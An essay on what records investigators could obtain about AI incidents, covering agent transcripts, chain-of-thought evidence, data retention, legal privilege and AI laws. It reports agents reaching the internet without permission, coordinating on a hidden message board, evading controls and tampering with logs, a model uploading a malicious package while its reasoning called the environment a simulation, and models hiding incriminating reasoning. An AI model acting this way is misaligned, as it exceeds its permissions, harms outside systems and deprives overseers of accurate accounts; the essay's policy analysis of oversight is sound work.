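An agent's transcript does not show which managers learned what the agent had done. According to the same report, around May 26 an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On June 27, on-call staff linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that nobody needed to stop it. OpenAI says that in early July the message board was still not apparent to the leaders responsible for responding to incidents. An outsider would need the staff's own messages and testimony to check that.

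Models also write out reasoning before they act, which developers call a chain of thought. This reasoning is not necessarily proof of intent, though investigators might read it as they would an executive's private journal. Anthropic learned to interpret it more carefully in 2026, after several Claude models attacked real systems during security exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Its written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, and Anthropic at first reported that the models seemed to have believed this.

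Anthropic then re-ran the model from chosen points in the transcript with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased, and that Anthropic should not have relied on the model's account of its beliefs. Investigators should treat a model's written reasoning like a witness's statement and check it against the model's actions.

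Investigators can re-run an AI model's decision with the facts changed, which they can't do with an employee's decision. This works only if the developer has kept the transcript, the right version of the model and enough of the test environment.

Written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence, even when all of it is kept, if newer models continue to reveal less in it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI bases its worry about evasion largely on tests in which it told the model to avoid detection.

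Staff conversations with AI models could supply some of the missing evidence about people. A product manager who once asked a colleague whether to ship after a failed test might now ask an AI assistant. The exchange could show what the manager knew, what worried them and what they were told, which is what investigators most wanted from Google's missing chats. Herrick's *Navigating Litigation Privilege Risk in the Age of AI* (2026) predicts that litigants will soon demand AI prompts and answers as routinely as emails.

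### Why the records may last

Developers have a practical reason to keep technical records, since engineers need them to find out why a model failed. After its four known incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million stored transcripts from tests, training and agents' subtasks. Simple software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents again and no others as serious. One of the four dated from January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August, so the transcript had survived about seven months before anyone knew it mattered.

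OpenAI likewise reviewed reasoning and actions from millions of past training and evaluation attempts. Both companies found embarrassing material in their archives and published it, which is the best evidence that such records last. But both were reporting on themselves, and neither said in its account what it had already deleted.

Automatic recording also removes the choice that Google left to its employees. Since August 2026, OpenAI has required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists automatic monitoring of staff's use of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and of proposed changes to its software.

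A company can monitor transcripts without keeping them, because software can scan a conversation and then discard it. OpenAI's announcements explain in some detail what it monitors but don't give a retention period. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with Californian and European law, gives none either.

Other companies may hold evidence too. Hugging Face's investigation found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that OpenAI's agents had used, which helped the two companies connect their inquiries on July 20. A victim's logs are useful because the developer can't delete them. Copies held by a developer's cloud supplier are harder to obtain. The developer may have encrypted them, and American law generally stops service providers from giving the contents of a customer's communications to private litigants, who have to ask the customer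 instead.

### Why they may be missing

Some of these records are much more expensive to store than others. If Anthropic's 481 million transcripts averaged one megabyte each, which is a guess, they would fill 481 terabytes. Storing them would cost about $10,000 a month at a typical list price of two cents per gigabyte, a trivial sum for a leading developer. Saved versions of a model are much larger. One with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, might take up two terabytes, and a single training run can produce many versions. A developer is therefore more likely to have the transcript of an incident than every version of the model needed to re-run it.

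Monitoring an AI system's activity takes more computing power than storing transcripts of it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity itself. A developer short of computing power might leave some activity unmonitored, but it could still save the transcripts and search them later.

For customers' conversations, short retention is a bigger problem than cost. Anthropic keeps traffic on its most capable models for 30 days and then deletes it "in almost all cases", according to a policy quoted in lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. If a customer's misuse went undiscovered for seven months, as the January incident did, most of the conversations would be gone unless Anthropic had flagged them earlier. The privacy argument for deletion is stronger here than for Google's staff chats, because the conversations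 contain customers' secrets and software.

A court can suspend automatic deletion. In May 2025 Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and from that September it no longer had to save new conversations. The order preserved a huge number of records, but it came well over a year after *The New York Times* had sued and could not restore conversations already deleted.

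Some activity never produces the record an investigator would look for. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological and chemical weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and logging of suspicious exchanges. The raw transcripts could still be searched, but Anthropic had no list of the exchanges its filters should have caught. OpenAI has acknowledged that, before the August changes, it did not monitor every training run or other use of its models that involved tools. Outside reviewers have also found gaps in developers' monitoring. Greenblatt (2026) reports that agents in the Hugging Face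 incident tried to tamper with logs.

People can still decide things aloud or in disappearing messages, which a former executive says were normal at xAI. Someone may ask a model to analyse a failed test, then agree with a colleague by phone to ignore the failure.

The evidence suggests that investigators would probably be able to obtain records of how models behave in a developer's own tests and training, but not records of customers' activity from more than a few weeks ago or of why managers acted as they did.

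### Safety tests commissioned through lawyers

A developer can keep a record and still withhold it. Suppose a developer fears a lawsuit over a dangerous model, and its law firm hires outside specialists to test the model and report to the lawyers. The developer could claim work-product protection for the report, and also attorney-client privilege if the lawyers needed the specialists' help to give legal advice. Neither would protect ordinary test results that existed before the lawyers hired the specialists.

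OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident partly followed this pattern. OpenAI says the response involved outside lawyers and experts "retained to assist counsel", including the security firm CrowdStrike. It also let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that they spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises and that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. There appears to be no public dispute over CrowdStrike's work, but the arrangement would give OpenAI a basis for withholding it while the independent report remains public.

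Data breach cases are the closest precedent. In 2019 a hacker took information about roughly 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, a security firm, for help with such incidents. After the breach, the bank's law firm signed a new agreement for Mandiant to do essentially the same work but report to the lawyers. When customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report, Capital One claimed work-product protection.

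In May 2020 Magistrate Judge John Anderson, in Virginia, ordered Capital One to produce the Mandiant report, and a district judge upheld the order that June. Anderson found that the bank had not shown that the report would have been substantially different without the prospect of litigation. Capital One had first paid Mandiant from a retainer it classed as a business expense. It had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants, which suggested that it needed the report for more than the lawsuit.

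The ruling did not expose every lawyer-led inquiry. In 2015 a Minnesota judge let the retailer Target withhold most of the disputed documents produced in an investigation for its lawyers, because Target had run an ordinary investigation alongside it. Companies could learn from the two cases to keep the lawyers' investigation separate, share its findings with few people and write down as little as possible.

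Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty people, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators, for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that many breach lawyers limited what investigators wrote and shared in order to protect privilege claims. Interviewees described lawyers telling investigators not to recommend improvements in writing, and sometimes not to write a final report. Lawyers also limited investigators' direct contact with the company's technical staff and restricted who could read the findings. Some preferred investigators who did not already know the company's systems, because an existing business relationship could weaken a privilege claim, as it had for Capital One.

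The three researchers concluded that, as a result, companies learned less from attacks and stayed more vulnerable. They proposed making breach investigations confidential whether or not a lawyer ran them, and requiring companies to disclose specific forensic evidence in return. Their interviews are good evidence of how these practices work and why lawyers favour them, but don't establish what share of investigations used these practices, because the interviewees were not a random sample.

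AI safety testing differs from a breach investigation in ways that should make privilege harder to claim. A breach investigation begins after an attack, when lawsuits are likely. Developers test models throughout training, mostly to improve them and decide whether to release them, and would do so even if nobody sued. A work-product claim over routine test results is therefore weak under Anderson's test. Outsiders can also repeat many tests on a publicly available model, but they cannot repeat a break-in to find out what the hacker took.

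Other differences between data breaches and AI testing favour secrecy. A breached company is at least partly a victim, but an AI developer made the system being tested and may face more blame for the results. Outsiders can't repeat tests on an unreleased model, or on an old version that the developer has deleted. A new test also wouldn't show them what the original testers recommended. If a lawyer told testers to report their worst findings by phone, the test scores would still exist, but investigators would lose the clearest evidence that managers had been warned. No public evidence shows that an AI developer has done this.

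### Conversations with an AI system

In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan ruled on whether privilege covers a conversation with a chatbot. Bradley Heppner, later charged with securities and wire fraud, had hired lawyers and knew he was a target of the government's investigation. He used the consumer version of Claude, on his own initiative, to organise his thoughts about his defence. Some of his prompts included things his lawyers had told him. The FBI found the results on devices it seized when it arrested him, and his lawyers claimed privilege over 31 documents.

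Gibson Dunn's *AI Privilege Waivers* (2026) gives three reasons why Rakoff rejected the privilege claim. First, Claude is not a lawyer, and privilege depends on a "trusting human relationship" with a licensed professional. Second, Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality, because the privacy policy allowed Anthropic to train on his conversations and disclose them to others, including the government. Third, he had not used Claude to get legal advice, which the service said it could not give. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. Rakoff also denied work-product protection because no lawyer had directed the work and the documents did not reflect a lawyer's strategy when Heppner created them. He acknowledged that the result might have differed if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude.

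Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti, in Michigan, reached a different result that month in a civil case. Cleary Gottlieb reports that he treated a self-represented litigant's ChatGPT exchanges as protected work product. In civil cases a party's own work can qualify, and a litigant without a lawyer has to direct that work alone. The two judges therefore disagree less than it appears, though Patti's reasoning could also help a litigant with a lawyer. Neither decision binds other courts.

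One of Rakoff's reasons largely does not apply to an AI developer's staff, because an employee who uses the company's own model on its own computers has not given the conversation to an outsider. Many business contracts for AI services also restrict what the supplier can do with the data. But confidentiality alone does not create privilege. If a manager asks an internal assistant whether to release a model that has failed a test, no lawyer is involved and the manager is usually not asking for legal advice. An opponent could probably obtain the exchange under either judge's approach, provided it survived.

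A company could try to change that by having its lawyers tell staff to use the assistant. Gibson Dunn recommends using AI for expected litigation only when lawyers direct it, and making that direction clear in privilege logs. This is sensible for real legal work, but a standing instruction from the legal department that covered every conversation about a model's risks could become a new version of Google's "please advise" emails. Judges would then have to decide what each conversation was mainly for, as they already do with email.

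### Which laws require the records to exist

Developers keep most of these records by choice. The main AI laws require summaries, reports and technical documents, but they require much less of the raw material that developers use to write them.

| Law | In force | Main records required | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 for most; August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Automatic logs and technical documentation | At least six months for logs; ten years for documentation |
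| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | Documentation of training and testing; incident records for the riskiest models | Ten years for the copy held by a non-EU developer's representative |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports | Five years for material redacted from published documents |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar to California's | Apparently none for raw test records |

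The EU's logging rules, in Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the AI Act, look the most useful to investigators. They require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and they require both the supplier and the organisation using the system to keep any logs they control for at least six months. But "high-risk" refers to particular uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The rules do not cover a developer's internal training or a general-purpose chatbot that nobody uses for such a purpose. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year to postpone them.

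Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make general-purpose models to document training, testing and evaluation results and to give this documentation to the AI Office on request. Article 55 adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk", including documented adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents "without undue delay". Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed a voluntary code of practice that commits them to keep model documentation for ten years and data about serious incidents for five. None of these rules requires a developer to keep every transcript, or gives an American litigant a right to the documents.

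California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The requirement to keep redacted material for five years is valuable because it preserves what a company chose to hide from the public, but it does not cover training logs, agents' transcripts or staff messages that were never part of a published document.

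SB 53 also defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers, for example, death or injury after a loss of control. It also covers a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents got around its controls during a test of hacking skill, and nobody was hurt, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the law required a report. OpenAI says it analyses each incident to decide whether it must report it, so the company makes the first judgment.

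New York's law sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have helped investigators far more by requiring developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. On March 27, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments she had negotiated, which brought the law closer to California's and appear to have dropped that requirement.

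Whistleblower protection matters because an employee can describe a decision made aloud or tell an investigator which record to request. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people within the company. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Those provisions do not protect an engineer with other duties or a contractor who sees a failed test, though California's general law may protect a report of illegal conduct.

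MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the law's final text omits whistleblower protections and outside audits. New York's general labour law still protects employees who report a substantial danger to public health or safety. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, but it is unclear how much it protects someone who works in San Francisco.

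Companies have begun to publish more than these laws require. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary process for disclosing misbehaviour, along with six reports. The Next Web reported that Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wants the law to make companies publish agents' transcripts, including the engineers' requests. Publishing full transcripts would help outsiders understand an incident, but it could also expose private data and working methods of attack. Requiring companies to keep the transcripts and show them to a regulator instead would avoid most of that harm.

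New York may be able to create such a duty without a new statute. The amended RAISE Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department already requires banks and insurers to keep some cybersecurity audit trails for at least three years. A similar period for AI developers would have covered the seven months Anthropic took to find its January incident.
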